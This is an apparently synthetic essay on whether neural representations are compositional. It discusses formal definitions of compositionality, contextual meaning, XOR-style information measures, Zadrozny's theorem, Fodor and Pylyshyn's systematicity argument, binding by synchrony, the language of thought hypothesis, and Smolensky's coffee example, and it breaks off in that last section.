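# Whether the meaning of neural activity can be divided into stable parts

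## What it means for neural activity to have meaningful parts

Neuroscientists explain a good deal of behaviour by saying that brain activity represents things such as the tilt of an edge, the number of dots on a screen or the animal's position in a room. Many scientists and philosophers think of this activity as being like language, with neurons or patterns of activity in place of words. Each word in a sentence has a meaning, and a reader who knows the words and the grammar can work out a sentence they have never seen before. Others doubt that the meaning of neural activity divides into stable parts in this way, because one neuron may respond to one thing in one task and to something else in the next. A fair amount of the dispute arises because people make different claims that sound alike.

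For example, many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes, fire most when an edge or striped pattern is at a particular angle. The firing is the vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing, and the angle is the content, which is what the vehicle represents. A scientist who records many of these neurons can fit a decoder, a statistical rule that estimates the angle from their firing.

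A decoder shows that the firing carries information about the angle, but not that the brain uses that information. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes decoders from content assignments. A content assignment maps activity to an estimated feature in the way that later stages of the brain read it. Suppose the stripes lie 30 degrees from vertical and a monkey reports 25. If the content assignment gives 25 for the activity on that trial, V1 misrepresented the angle. If it gives 30, the error arose further downstream. A decoder doesn't have to match how the brain reads the activity. With a sophisticated enough model, scientists can decode an object's category from early visual areas, although neurons specific to object category appear only at later stages.

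A fixed content assignment gives each vehicle one content, whatever the context or the state of the animal. Whether V1 has one for angle depends on how much activity counts as the vehicle. When the contrast of the stripes rises, a single neuron keeps its preferred angle but fires faster. A middling rate is then ambiguous, because it can come from either faint stripes at the preferred angle or bold stripes at a somewhat different angle. Across a whole population, the ambiguity can disappear. Pohl and colleagues cite work from 2012 in which Berens and co-workers recovered the angle from V1 populations regardless of contrast. This shows that a decoder can recover the angle, but how later stages of the brain read it is still an open question.

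### The definition

Compositionality is a notion from the study of language, where it has an exact form. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality*, start from a set of expressions, some rules for combining them, and a function m that gives each meaningful expression its meaning. The function m is compositional if every rule *a* has a matching operation on meanings, rₐ, such that

m(a(e₁, …, eₙ)) = rₐ(m(e₁), …, m(eₙ)).

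The left side is the meaning of the whole formed by joining the parts, and the right side is the result of combining the parts' meanings. For "dogs bark", *a* is the rule that joins a noun to a verb, and rₐ takes the meanings of "dogs" and "bark" and returns the meaning of the sentence. In a brain, the e's would be vehicles and *a* would be some way of combining them, such as two populations of neurons firing together.

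The meaning of a complex expression depends as much on the rule that combines its parts as on the parts. "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" contain the same terms but mean different things. John Buridan, a fourteenth-century logician, held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify, which would make these two sentences signify the same thing. The modern definition avoids this problem because rₐ can be any function, including one that is sensitive to order.

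A second way to state the principle is more useful for finding counterexamples. If two parts have the same meaning, swapping one for the other never changes the meaning of the whole. Pagin and Westerståhl show that this substitution test is equivalent to the equation, provided that the parts of meaningful expressions are themselves meaningful. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, gives an example of a failure from the semanticists Groenendijk and Stokhof. "A man is walking in the park" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park", but when "He whistles" is added after each, the results differ in meaning. So if the meaning of a sentence is just the conditions under which it is true, short discourses in English are not compositional.

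The principle is also weaker than it looks. It requires only that the same parts, combined in the same way, never yield two different wholes. It places no limit on what meanings are, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could work out the whole from the parts. It holds automatically if every expression means the same thing, and also if no two expressions do, because there are then no synonyms to substitute in the substitution test.

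### Adding a context

"I am hungry" means something different for each speaker, so many theorists let the meaning function take a context c as well as an expression. The equation becomes

m(a(e₁, …, eₙ), c) = rₐ(m(e₁, c), …, m(eₙ, c)).

This is still compositionality, because for a fixed context c, m(e, c) is an ordinary meaning function of e alone. The equation then reduces to the earlier one, and the substitution test applies within that context as before. Compositionality doesn't require m(e, c) to equal m(e, c′) for another context c′, so every part may change its meaning between contexts, as long as the meaning of the whole in each context follows from what the parts mean there.

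One thing does stay constant across contexts, and that is the operation rₐ. If all the parts mean the same in two contexts, the whole must mean the same in both. Pagin and Westerståhl point out that this can fail. Perhaps "It rains" concerns London when somebody says it in London and Paris when somebody says it in Paris, although neither "it" nor "rains" is sensitive to place. They therefore also define a weaker principle, in which the operation itself may consult the context:

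m(a(e₁, …, eₙ), c) = rₐ(m(e₁, c), …, m(eₙ, c), c).

A third option is to ask about standing meaning, the whole pattern of what an expression means in each context. The standing meaning of "I", for example, is roughly "whoever is speaking". According to Westerståhl's *Questions about Compositionality*, the strict contextual principle implies the weaker one, which implies compositionality for standing meanings, but neither converse holds in general. Someone who reports that a system is compositional "once context is taken into account" could therefore be making any of three claims.

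Sometimes the whole supplies the context for its own parts. Inside quotation marks, "brother" stands for a word rather than a relative, so "male sibling" cannot replace it. Westerståhl thinks quotation is perhaps the clearest counterexample to ordinary compositionality. Quotation can still be treated as compositional if the rule of combination also gives each part a context, and the part's meaning depends on that context. An account of nervous systems needs this version more than the one in which speakers and places supply the context, because the context of one neuron's firing consists largely of what other neurons are doing.

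### Three claims that come apart

People who call thought or neural activity compositional often mean more than the equation. They may also mean that each part keeps the same content in every context (a fixed content assignment), or that a representation has one correct division into parts (a canonical decomposition). Neither claim implies compositionality or is implied by it.

In an example from the philosopher John Searle, "cut the grass" and "cut the cake" describe different sorts of activity, so the content of "cut" arguably changes with its object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality*, this does not threaten the principle of compositionality. The phrase is compositional if the shifted content of "cut" and the content of "the grass" together determine what it means, even if "cut" has no fixed content. A counterexample would be a phrase whose meaning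 changed while the meaning of every word in it stayed the same. Searle's phrases also divide obviously into verb and object, so an expression can have a canonical decomposition even if its parts lack fixed contents.

Parts of neural activity can have stable meanings without determining the meaning of their combination. Imagine an animal in which firing in neuron A always means "food" and firing in neuron B always means "danger", while the two firing together mean "approach" if the animal is hungry and "flee" if it is not. The meaning of the combination depends on hunger as well as on the two parts, even though the parts keep their meanings and are combined in the same way each time.

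A system can have the other two properties without having a canonical decomposition. Suppose one unit represents a rat's distance east of a corner, x, and another represents its distance north, y. The rat's position follows from x and y, and each unit represents the same quantity in every context. But the position also follows from x + y and x − y, and each of those keeps its content in every context too. Arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other. Similarly, Westerståhl notes that the sentence "Henry knows some students" can be split after "Henry", into "knows" and its two neighbours, or in several other ways, and that a meaning function can be compositional for all of these divisions at once.

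Whether decimal numerals are compositional depends on how they are divided. Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, compares a grammar that splits off the last digit with one that splits off the first. Splitting 352 into 35 and 2 gives its value as 10 × 35 + 2, and the same rule works for every numeral. Zadrozny proves that when the first digit is split off instead, as in 3 and 52, no polynomial in the values of the two parts gives the right answer for all numerals. In fact, no function does, because 52 and 052 have the same value, but putting a 3 in front of them gives 352 and 3052. A grammar that permitted only the division after the first digit would therefore have a canonical decomposition and still fail the substitution test.

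Evidence against one of these claims therefore does not refute the others. If a neuron responds to different things in different tasks, that is evidence that the neuron has no fixed content, but the activity it belongs to may still be compositional. The encyclopedia entry makes a similar point about the long dispute between classical theories of mind, which describe thought as the manipulation of symbols, and connectionist theories, which describe it as activity in networks. Much of that dispute is about whether thoughts have meaningful constituents at all and whether those constituents contribute the same thing everywhere, although philosophers usually present it as a dispute about compositionality. The argument from systematicity, that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", depends on stable word meanings as well as on compositionality.

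### Two kinds of context-dependence

Neural activity can be "context-dependent" in two ways, and only the second rules out assigning a fixed content to each pattern. In the first, several patterns carry the same content, as "brother" and "male sibling" do. For example, V1 responds differently to faint and bold vertical stripes, but both responses can stand for "vertical". A decoder fitted in one context may fail in the other, but adding entries to a dictionary of patterns and their contents fixes this, because each pattern still has a single content. In the second, one pattern carries several contents, as the word "bank" does, so no dictionary that lists patterns alone can be correct, however many entries it has.

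The purest example of the ambiguous kind needs only three binary variables. A stimulus s and a context c are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A unit r (distinct from the operation rₐ above) fires exactly when s and c differ.

| s | c | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

When r fires, two equally likely rows of the table remain, and s is 1 in only one of them. The rule "r firing means s = 1" is therefore right half the time, no better than chance. Knowing that r is silent is no more helpful. But r copies s when the context c is 0 and reverses it when c is 1, so r and c together always determine s.

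Information theory puts numbers on this. The entropy of s, written H(s), measures the uncertainty about s, and for a fair two-way choice it is 1 bit. The mutual information between s and r is the part of that uncertainty which knowing r removes:

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

With the context known, the result is as different as it could be:

I(s; r | c) = H(s | c) − H(s | r, c) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

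The context c alone also carries 0 bits about s, since the two are independent. Only r and c together carry the full bit. Pohl and colleagues discuss the same case, which engineers call XOR, and give r a fixed content again by treating it as representing the difference between s and c.

Their measures also show why experimenters can confuse the two kinds of context-dependence. They define the sensitivity of r to s as I(s; r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about s that r removes. They define its invariance to c as 1 − I(c; r | s)/H(r | s), which falls to 0 when the context accounts for all the variation left in r with the stimulus held fixed. A pair of units, p, that copies s and c side by side has two patterns for each value of s, one for each context, and every pattern corresponds to only one value of s. Both p and r have an invariance of 0, but p has a sensitivity of 1 and r has a sensitivity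 of 0. So finding that a neural response changes with context is not enough to establish whether a fixed content assignment is possible. Experimenters also have to ask whether a decoder that is not told the context can recover the stimulus.

The result that r alone carries no information about s also depends on how often each context occurs. If c is 0 on nine trials out of ten, "r firing means s = 1" is right nine times out of ten, and r alone carries about 0.53 bits about s. If c is 0 for the whole experiment, r looks like a perfect detector of s. This example illustrates Pohl and colleagues' warning that every measurement of this sort is relative to the experimental setup.

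The system is still compositional, even though r has no fixed content about s. If we add a unit q that copies a second stimulus t, then r and q firing together in context 0 means that s is 1 and t is 1. In context 1, it means that s is 0 and t is 1. In both contexts, the same operation, conjunction, combines what r means there with what q means there, so the contextual equation holds.

### Can any meaning function be made compositional?

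Zadrozny is better known for a theorem that seems to drain the principle of its interest. Take any expressions that combine in pairs, and any meaning function m, however irregular. Zadrozny shows that there is another function μ such that, for all expressions x and y,

μ(x·y) = μ(x)(μ(y)) and μ(x)(x) = m(x).

The new meaning of each expression is a function that works like a lookup table. One entry returns the old meaning when the input is the expression itself. The other entries list, for every possible partner, the new meaning of the combination. His example is "high seas", where "high" has nothing to do with height. The new meaning of "high" has an entry for "wall" that leads to a high wall and an entry for "seas" that leads to an open sea. The idiom is now compositional because its meaning is written into one of its words. Requiring the meaning function to be computable does not rule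 this out, because if the set of expressions and the old meaning function m are computable, so is the new meaning function μ.

A neuroscientist could define the content of a neuron's firing as the complete list of what every larger pattern containing that firing represents. The content of each larger pattern would then follow from the content of the part by definition, so no recording could show otherwise.

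Pagin and Westerståhl reply that constructing a compositional meaning function that preserves the old meanings is even easier than the theorem suggests, and that this ease is the problem. If m is the original meaning function, one can replace the meaning of each expression e with the pair (m(e), e). No two expressions then have the same meaning, so the new function is trivially compositional, and the old meaning is still there as the first member of the pair. But this construction reveals nothing about m. They say that a new meaning function is of interest only if it agrees with the old one in some suitable sense, and they know of no mathematical result guaranteeing that a compositional function of that kind can always be found.

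An obvious requirement is that the new function assign the same value to expressions that mean the same. Suppose x₁ and x₂ mean the same, but x₁·y and x₂·y do not. Zadrozny's construction removes this counterexample by giving x₁ and x₂ different tables. Westerståhl objects that the only reason anyone has offered for thinking x₁ and x₂ differ in meaning is the wish to save the equation. Groenendijk and Stokhof also changed what counts as meaning, to deal with the man in the park. They moved from truth conditions to a more dynamic notion of meaning, which kept the intuition that the two discourses differ. No general existence theorem would have provided this kind of semantic analysis.

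Zadrozny draws a milder conclusion from the theorem than its reputation suggests. He proposes limiting the functions that may combine meanings, for instance to polynomials. Some grammars then count as compositional, while others, including one for numerals, do not. His later paper, *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, instead requires the compositional encoding to be the shortest available. Either restriction gives the principle some content again, but someone has to justify the choice of functions or of the language used to measure length.

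Westerståhl discusses two results related to Zadrozny's. Theo Janssen proved that any assignment of meanings to a recursively enumerable set of strings (one that a computer program could list) can be made compositional if the theorist may invent a new syntax for them. Johan van Benthem observed that, in the usual case, one can freely choose the meanings of the simple expressions and the operations on meanings, and a compositional assignment for the complex expressions will follow. Zadrozny changes what the parts mean, Janssen changes what the parts are, and van Benthem does not fix the meanings of the wholes in advance. Each result therefore relaxes a constraint that a serious objection to compositionality keeps.

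To show that neural activity is non-compositional, a researcher must first specify, before looking at the outcome, how the activity divides into parts, how the parts combine, when two parts count as having the same content, what the wholes' contents are, and what the context is. The researcher must then find two parts that have the same content in that context but produce wholes with different contents when combined in the same way with the same partner. Linguists can ask speakers whether two expressions mean the same thing, but neuroscientists must judge sameness of content by other means, such as what the animal does or what later stages of the brain do with the activity.

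Whether the unit r passes the substitution test depends on how contents are assigned. If c is treated as a second part and contents concern only s, then firing and silence in r have the same content, since neither alone gives any information about s. But when c = 0, firing means s = 1 and silence means s = 0, so swapping one for the other changes the content of the whole, and the test fails. If r's firing instead means that s and c differ, the test no longer fails, though the neurons behave the same way. The failure therefore counts only against the first assignment, and anyone who uses it as an objection needs a reason for that assignment that doesn't depend on the test's result.

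## The case for parts with fixed meanings

One argument for giving the parts of a representation fixed contents is based on what minds can do and doesn't depend on the outcome of a substitution test. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that this is because the two thoughts consist of the same parts, and each part means much the same in both. They were writing against connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections.

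Both sides agreed that mental states represent things but disagreed about whether those states have constituents, meaning parts that themselves represent something. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a network with one node that stands for "A and B" and another that stands for A. Exciting the "A and B" node excites the A node. Only the label on the "A and B" node has parts, not the node itself, and the network would run the same way without its labels. The second machine writes expressions on a tape, and it writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. The expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", and the same operation works on every conjunction, however long.

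Fodor and Pylyshyn call the second kind of machine classical. They mean that a classical brain has physical states that correspond to the symbols and their parts, and that this structure causes the brain's behaviour. Spreading a node across many neurons doesn't make a network classical, because the individual neurons may not represent anything.

### The argument of 1988

The oldest argument for constituents is based on productivity. If there is no limit to the number of thoughts a person could in principle have, a finite brain must construct them from a finite stock of parts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that human thought is unlimited, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and longer sentences built in the same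 way, so embedding one clause in another can't fully explain the difficulty. But they are willing to set productivity aside, because they think systematicity supports the same conclusion with a weaker premise.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise is that the ability to think some thoughts brings with it the ability to think others. A tourist with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that thinkers don't either. They extend the claim to animals. If animal minds weren't systematic in this way, they argue, it would be common to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical question and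 say they are "prepared to bet" on the answer.

Both sides agree that having a thought means being in a representational state. So if two thoughts always come together, something must connect the two states, and Fodor and Pylyshyn propose that they share parts. This is an inference to the best explanation, because the complexity of a thought doesn't prove that the state carrying it has parts. A connectionist can agree that the thought "P and Q" includes the thought P, while holding that the brain state that carries it has no parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that there seems to be no other explanation available.

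So far the argument supports shared parts, but not parts with fixed meanings. Fodor and Pylyshyn add context-independence to explain why systematically related thoughts are also related in meaning. People who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", but they may not understand "quarks are made of gluons". Shared words don't explain this if the words change meaning when they change places. So Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that each word makes "approximately the same semantic contribution" to every expression in which it occurs. They call this the principle of compositionality, although it is closer to assigning each word a fixed content than to Pagin and Westerståhl's equation.

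Inference also seems to need stable parts. "Is a brown cow" entails "is brown", but it would not if "brown" meant brown before a noun and dead after a verb. Fodor and Pylyshyn further claim that people who can draw an inference of one logical form can generally draw others of the same form. For example, anyone who infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" and from a version with four people also infers it from a version with three. A classical machine uses one operation for all three cases, but a network might use a separate connection for each, and nothing about networks in general guarantees that it has all three. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that if connectionists chose to study only networks without such gaps, they would still not have explained how nature produces only minds of that sort.

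### What "approximately" concedes

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that English words sometimes change their meaning. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket" when it means he died, and they point out that the idiom isn't systematically related even to "the man kicked over the bucket". On their view, a language is systematic to the extent that its words keep their meanings, so idioms fit the theory as long as systematicity fails where words don't keep their meanings.

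They also think people overestimate how often context changes meaning. "Chicken" refers to an animal in "feed the chicken" and to food in "chicken to eat", but they attribute this to the word having two separate meanings. If "feed the" could make a word for food refer to an animal, "feed the veal" should make sense too. They think "good", however, always has the same meaning, whether in "good book" or "good rest". It means something like "answers to the relevant interest", and the noun determines which interest that is.

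The treatment of "good" gives the word one meaning, a rule that takes a context and returns a result. A neuroscientist could likewise say that a neuron that responds to different things in different tasks has a fixed content, which is a rule of this kind. But without some limit on the rules, this would be no more informative than Zadrozny's lookup tables. The rule for "good" is at least short, and it extends to new cases. As Fodor and Pylyshyn note, people who don't know what a flurg is still know that a good flurg satisfies the relevant interest in flurgs.

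One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's own examples works only if a phrase keeps exactly the same meaning. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid only if "slower than" refers to the same relation each time. The connectionist Paul Smolensky had suggested that a symbol's meanings in different contexts might bear only a family resemblance to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that nobody has described a kind of similarity that would guarantee the conclusion. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to their own claim that meanings stay "approximately" the same across contexts.

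However, the meaning of "slower than" only has to stay the same for the length of the inference. The words on either side of it change from one premise to the next, while the task, the day and the thinker's hunger do not. A pattern of neural activity could therefore support the inference if its content did not depend on the neighbouring patterns, even if that content changed when the thinker began another task. The example counts against this dependence on neighbours, but it is compatible with most of the kinds of context-dependence that neuroscientists report.

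### Sentences and pictures

Fodor later accepted that the mind may also contain representations that are less like sentences. *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content* (Balog, 2009) explains his distinction between discursive representations, such as sentences and thoughts, and icons, such as photographs. A sentence has a canonical decomposition, because only some ways of dividing it give parts that contribute to its meaning. "Judas is an apostle" divides into a name and a predicate, but the letters "post" in "apostle" contribute nothing to what the sentence means. Icons instead follow what Fodor calls the picture principle: any part of a picture is a picture of part of what the whole shows. On this account, every piece of a photograph shows some of the scene wherever the photograph is cut, so no division is more correct than another.

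Fodor holds that icons, such as pictures, are compositional but, unlike thoughts, have no privileged parts. Balog doubts that pictures are compositional in the way sentences are. A patch of Leonardo's *Last Supper* depicts Judas's eyes only because of its place in the painting, and a matching patch in another painting might depict the markings on a snake. If Balog is right, the parts of pictures lack fixed contents as well as privileged boundaries.

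Fodor thought icons occur in early perception, and he proposed a way to detect them. Suppose someone wants to know whether anyone in a philosophy department has red hair. Searching a written list of members and their hair colours takes longer as the department grows. With a group photograph, a filter that passes only reddish light gives the answer in about the same time for five people or twenty-five. Psychologists call the slowing with the list an item effect, and Fodor took the absence of this effect as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, for an icon. His main example is Bela Julesz's experiments with pairs of random-dot images. The two images look identical, but some dots in one are slightly displaced. When each eye sees one image, the displaced region appears to stand out in depth. The visual system must have registered where the dots were, and Fodor argues that it did so without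 listing them one by one.

The picture principle is hard to apply to a brain. Balog points out that an arbitrary piece of a brain event, which may be tiny or scattered, is unlikely to represent a piece of the scene. Someone has to specify which neural parts the principle applies to, and Balog admits to having no solution.

In *Thinking in Images* (2023), the philosopher Piotr Kozak denies that every part of an image represents something, even for ordinary pictures. He argues that images have their own canonical decomposition. On his account, an image supplies rules for constructing and re-identifying what it shows, and its basic parts are the properties that those rules pick out. Vernazzani's *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition* reaches the same conclusion but bases it on perception. A viewer can't recognise anything in an arbitrary fragment of Philippe de Champaigne's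 portrait of Saint Augustine, so the fragment is like the letters "s sent" taken from "This sentence is meaningful". On this view, the proper parts of a picture are those that people pick out through their ability to separate and identify objects.

Fodor could answer that the fragment still shows some of the saint's surroundings, whether or not anyone can tell. The disagreement is then about whether a part must be usable by someone to represent anything. Pohl and colleagues' notion of neural content includes such a user, the later stages of the brain. If parts must be usable, the proper parts of a pattern of activity are the ones that later stages can read separately, and two stages that read the same activity differently could divide it differently.

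### How a brain could hold such parts

Suppose a brain has one group of neurons for red, one for green, one for squares and one for circles. All four groups fire when the person sees a red square and a green circle, and also when they see a green square and a red circle. Each group keeps its meaning, but their joint activity doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

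One proposed solution is synchronous firing. Neurons that represent features of the same object fire at the same moments, and neurons for another object fire at other moments. Werning (2002), in *How to Compose Contents*, illustrates systematicity with the thought that a red square is in a green circle, which also requires a way to mark which object is inside the other. With two more groups of neurons, one for the inner object and one for the outer, timing can distinguish all of these scenes:

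| Scene | Groups that fire together | Groups that fire together at other moments |
|---|---|---|
| Red square in green circle | red, square, inner | green, circle, outer |
| Red circle in green square | red, circle, inner | green, square, outer |
| Green circle in red square | green, circle, inner | red, square, outer |

The same six groups fire in every row, each with the same content. Only the timing changes, and it serves the same function as word order in English. The code also meets the classical requirement that the parts be physically present in the whole, since the neurons for "red" fire whenever the brain uses this code to represent a red thing. A brain that could represent the first scene would have everything it needed to represent the other two.

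Simple synchrony isn't enough when a scene has more structure. If a blue triangle inside a yellow star is added, the scene has two inner objects and two outer ones. Even if the neurons for each object fire together, at a different time from those for the other objects, the timing doesn't show which inner object belongs to which outer one, so some further mechanism has to group the objects into pairs.

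von der Malsburg (2018), in *Concerning the Neuronal Code*, makes this demand in general terms. Individual neurons seem to correspond to elementary symbols, each with its own feature or movement. But the mind represents an environment of great richness and constantly reuses fragments of old experience in new situations. A list of active symbols isn't enough for that, so the brain needs a way to combine them into larger symbols, and those into larger ones still. He proposes that a brain state consists of the active neurons together with the active connections between them, and that connections can switch on and off as fast as neurons do. He calls this a "radical deviation from current convictions".

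One mechanism he suggests for the switching would make fixed parts hard to recognise. Several neurons stand for the same feature but have different connections to the rest of the brain. They compete, and only the one whose connections fit what else is going on stays active. The set has a fixed meaning, but which neuron fires depends on the combination. Someone who recorded only one of these neurons would find that it responded to its feature in some contexts but not others, and could easily conclude that the brain had no stable symbol for that feature.

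### The modern case for a language of thought

Fodor's name for a system of mental symbols with classical structure was the language of thought. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend the idea mainly with experiments on perception, infants, animals and automatic thinking, where one might least expect anything like language. They make little use of systematicity and productivity. Instead they list six properties:

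| Property | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | One part can disappear while the others stay, as "square" can be deleted from "pink square object" |
| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it |
| Predicate–argument structure | A symbol for a property applies to a symbol for a thing, and the result is true or false |
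| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" |
| Inferential promiscuity | Reasoning can use the representation automatically, without help from a natural language |
| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for bottles without specifying a shape or colour |

They don't require a language of thought to have all six. They claim that the six tend to occur together, so finding some of them in a system makes the others more likely.

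Role-filler independence comes closest to the stability that Fodor and Pylyshyn needed. Discrete constituents alone don't provide it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues note that GREEN might be a separate part of both GREEN APPLE and GREEN PEN and still be a different symbol in each, because of the constituent it is combined with.

Much of the evidence that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite concerns object files, which are representations that the visual system uses to track an object and store information about it. People can keep track of a moving object after its colour changes or after they forget its colour. They forget an object's colour and orientation independently, and they may forget whether a book was open while remembering which book it was. They also attach features to the wrong objects. In one experiment, people followed several moving objects that had each briefly shown a numeral, and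 they sometimes swapped the numerals of two objects that had passed close together. These errors suggest that features are represented as separate parts that can be reused for different objects.

Relations seem to be reusable too. When Hafri and co-workers asked people to search for an image of a phone in a cup, people were more likely to respond by mistake to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table, as if the visual system had a representation of containment that applied to any pair of objects. Piantadosi and co-workers taught people invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models with a full set of logical operators matched people's learning better than models that compared new objects with remembered examples, and adding quantifiers such as "all" and "some" improved the match further.

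The journal published the article with 30 commentaries and a reply. In one commentary, *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators all fit human cognition poorly. For example, if logical operators underlie so much of perception and thought, people should find it far easier to reason with rules than they do. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attribute errors in reasoning to the way the mind forms and stores beliefs, rather than to the format of the beliefs. That may be right, but it makes success in reasoning weaker evidence for their view, just as it makes errors weaker evidence against it.

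Attah and Machery object that the six properties are too easy to find, since even a swapped colour counts as role-filler independence. The reply is that a swap during the first glance would prove little, because the visual system might have joined the features wrongly, but the swaps that matter happen after the features have been stored together. Nor is the test empty, because the results could have come out the other way. Some earlier researchers thought that an object's features shared a single place in memory, in which case they should fade together.

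Griffiths, Kumar and McCoy argue that a model containing symbols may predict what people learn even if their brains compute without symbols. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept the general point but say they rely on hundreds of behavioural experiments, not only on the success of models. Behaviour doesn't show which neural activity carries the information either. When a person moves the colour red from one remembered object to another, it shows that information about red is separable, but not whether the same neurons carry it for both objects.

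A commentary by Oved, Krishnaswamy, Pustejovsky and Hartshorne accepts that language-like representations play a part in thought, but raises the problem of words like "bottle". In "Mary drank the bottle and then smashed it", "the bottle" refers to the contents and "it" to the container. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues consider several responses without choosing between them, including two about how the mind stores such words. It might have a separate symbol for each sense, or it might have one symbol, BOTTLE, that points to a place in memory where the thinker finds whatever is needed on that occasion. On the second option, the symbol is stable and reusable but what it refers to changes with context, so a language of thought can have fixed symbols without fixed meanings.

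### From systematic thoughts to stable parts

Classical structure doesn't guarantee systematicity. As *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that a mind with compositional representations could still have the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed to networks. For example, a language could have the words "John", "Mary" and "loves", but a grammar that allows only "John" in first place. It would then include "John loves Mary", which has stable parts, but not "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn get both sentences by assuming that the two names belong to the same grammatical category and that the rule applies to the whole category. That assumption is plausible for English, but it goes beyond the claim that thoughts have constituents and needs its own explanation.

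Systematic thoughts don't guarantee classical parts either. For example, two units can represent the four thoughts in which John or Mary loves John or Mary. Unit u fires when the lover is Mary and is silent when the lover is John. Unit v fires when the lover and the loved are different people and is silent when they are the same. Together the units distinguish all four thoughts, but neither unit alone indicates who is loved.

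| Thought | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| John loves John | silent | silent |
| John loves Mary | silent | fires |
| Mary loves John | fires | fires |
| Mary loves Mary | fires | silent |

Any brain that has these units can think all four thoughts, so its thoughts are systematically related. But neither unit stands for the person loved. When v fires, that person is Mary if u is silent and John if u fires. We can still give v a fixed content, that the lover and the person loved are different people, but no word in "John loves Mary" has that content.

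Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this code works only because someone designed it for two people. If we add a third person, Susan, "different people" no longer determines who is loved, and the code has to be revised. A classical mind needs only one new symbol to think that Susan loves John and that John loves Susan. I think this is a better argument for stable parts than the original, because it depends on what a mind can do with something it has just learned, rather than on whether it has a complete set of familiar thoughts.

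Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small artificial languages and argued that it then matched human systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that the network performed poorly on rules even slightly different from those in its training. This counts against one rival explanation of systematicity, but it isn't evidence that brains use fixed parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument also can't rule out networks in general. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes David Chalmers's objection that the argument relies on basic features that networks keep even when they implement a classical machine, so if the argument worked, it would show that those classical machines aren't systematic either.

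Werning finds a further gap in Fodor's case. Even if systematicity requires the content of a complex thought to depend on the contents of simpler ones, it doesn't follow without another argument that the simpler representations must be physically present whenever the complex one is. Werning supplies an argument for this step. If a state's content depends only on its causes and effects, and those causal relations depend only on the state's constituents and their arrangement, then the simpler representations must be constituents. But Fodor couldn't use this argument, because he rejected theories that base content on causal role.

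A network that passed every behavioural test would still leave the question open, because it might have learned stable symbols during training. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) points out that defenders of the language of thought hypothesis can't simply assume that every such network has learned a language of thought. For the hypothesis to have substance, they have to say how representations combine, not only that they have constituents. For a brain, one such claim would be that the same activity stands for Mary whether she loves John or John loves her, and that later stages read it the same way in both cases.

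## The case for parts whose meaning depends on the whole

One can believe that mental states have meaningful parts without thinking that the same activity must stand for Mary in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that mental states have such parts, but he thought the two had overlooked networks in which each part is a pattern across many units. In those networks, he argued, the pattern for a part changes with the whole it belongs to.

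### Coffee in a cup

Smolensky's main example came from Pylyshyn. At a meeting in 1984, Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by taking its representation of a cup with coffee and subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee. Smolensky tries this on an imaginary network whose units stand for simple features. In the table, 1 means that a unit is active.

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
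|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is a pattern for coffee as it is in a cup, where the liquid has curved sides because the cup does. Smolensky then asks why anyone should start with a cup. Starting with a can, a tree or a man would leave different patterns. Coffee in a can is usually dry, for instance, so the unit for hot liquid would be inactive, and the berries on a coffee tree don't smell burnt. There is no good reason to call any one of these patterns the network's pattern for coffee.

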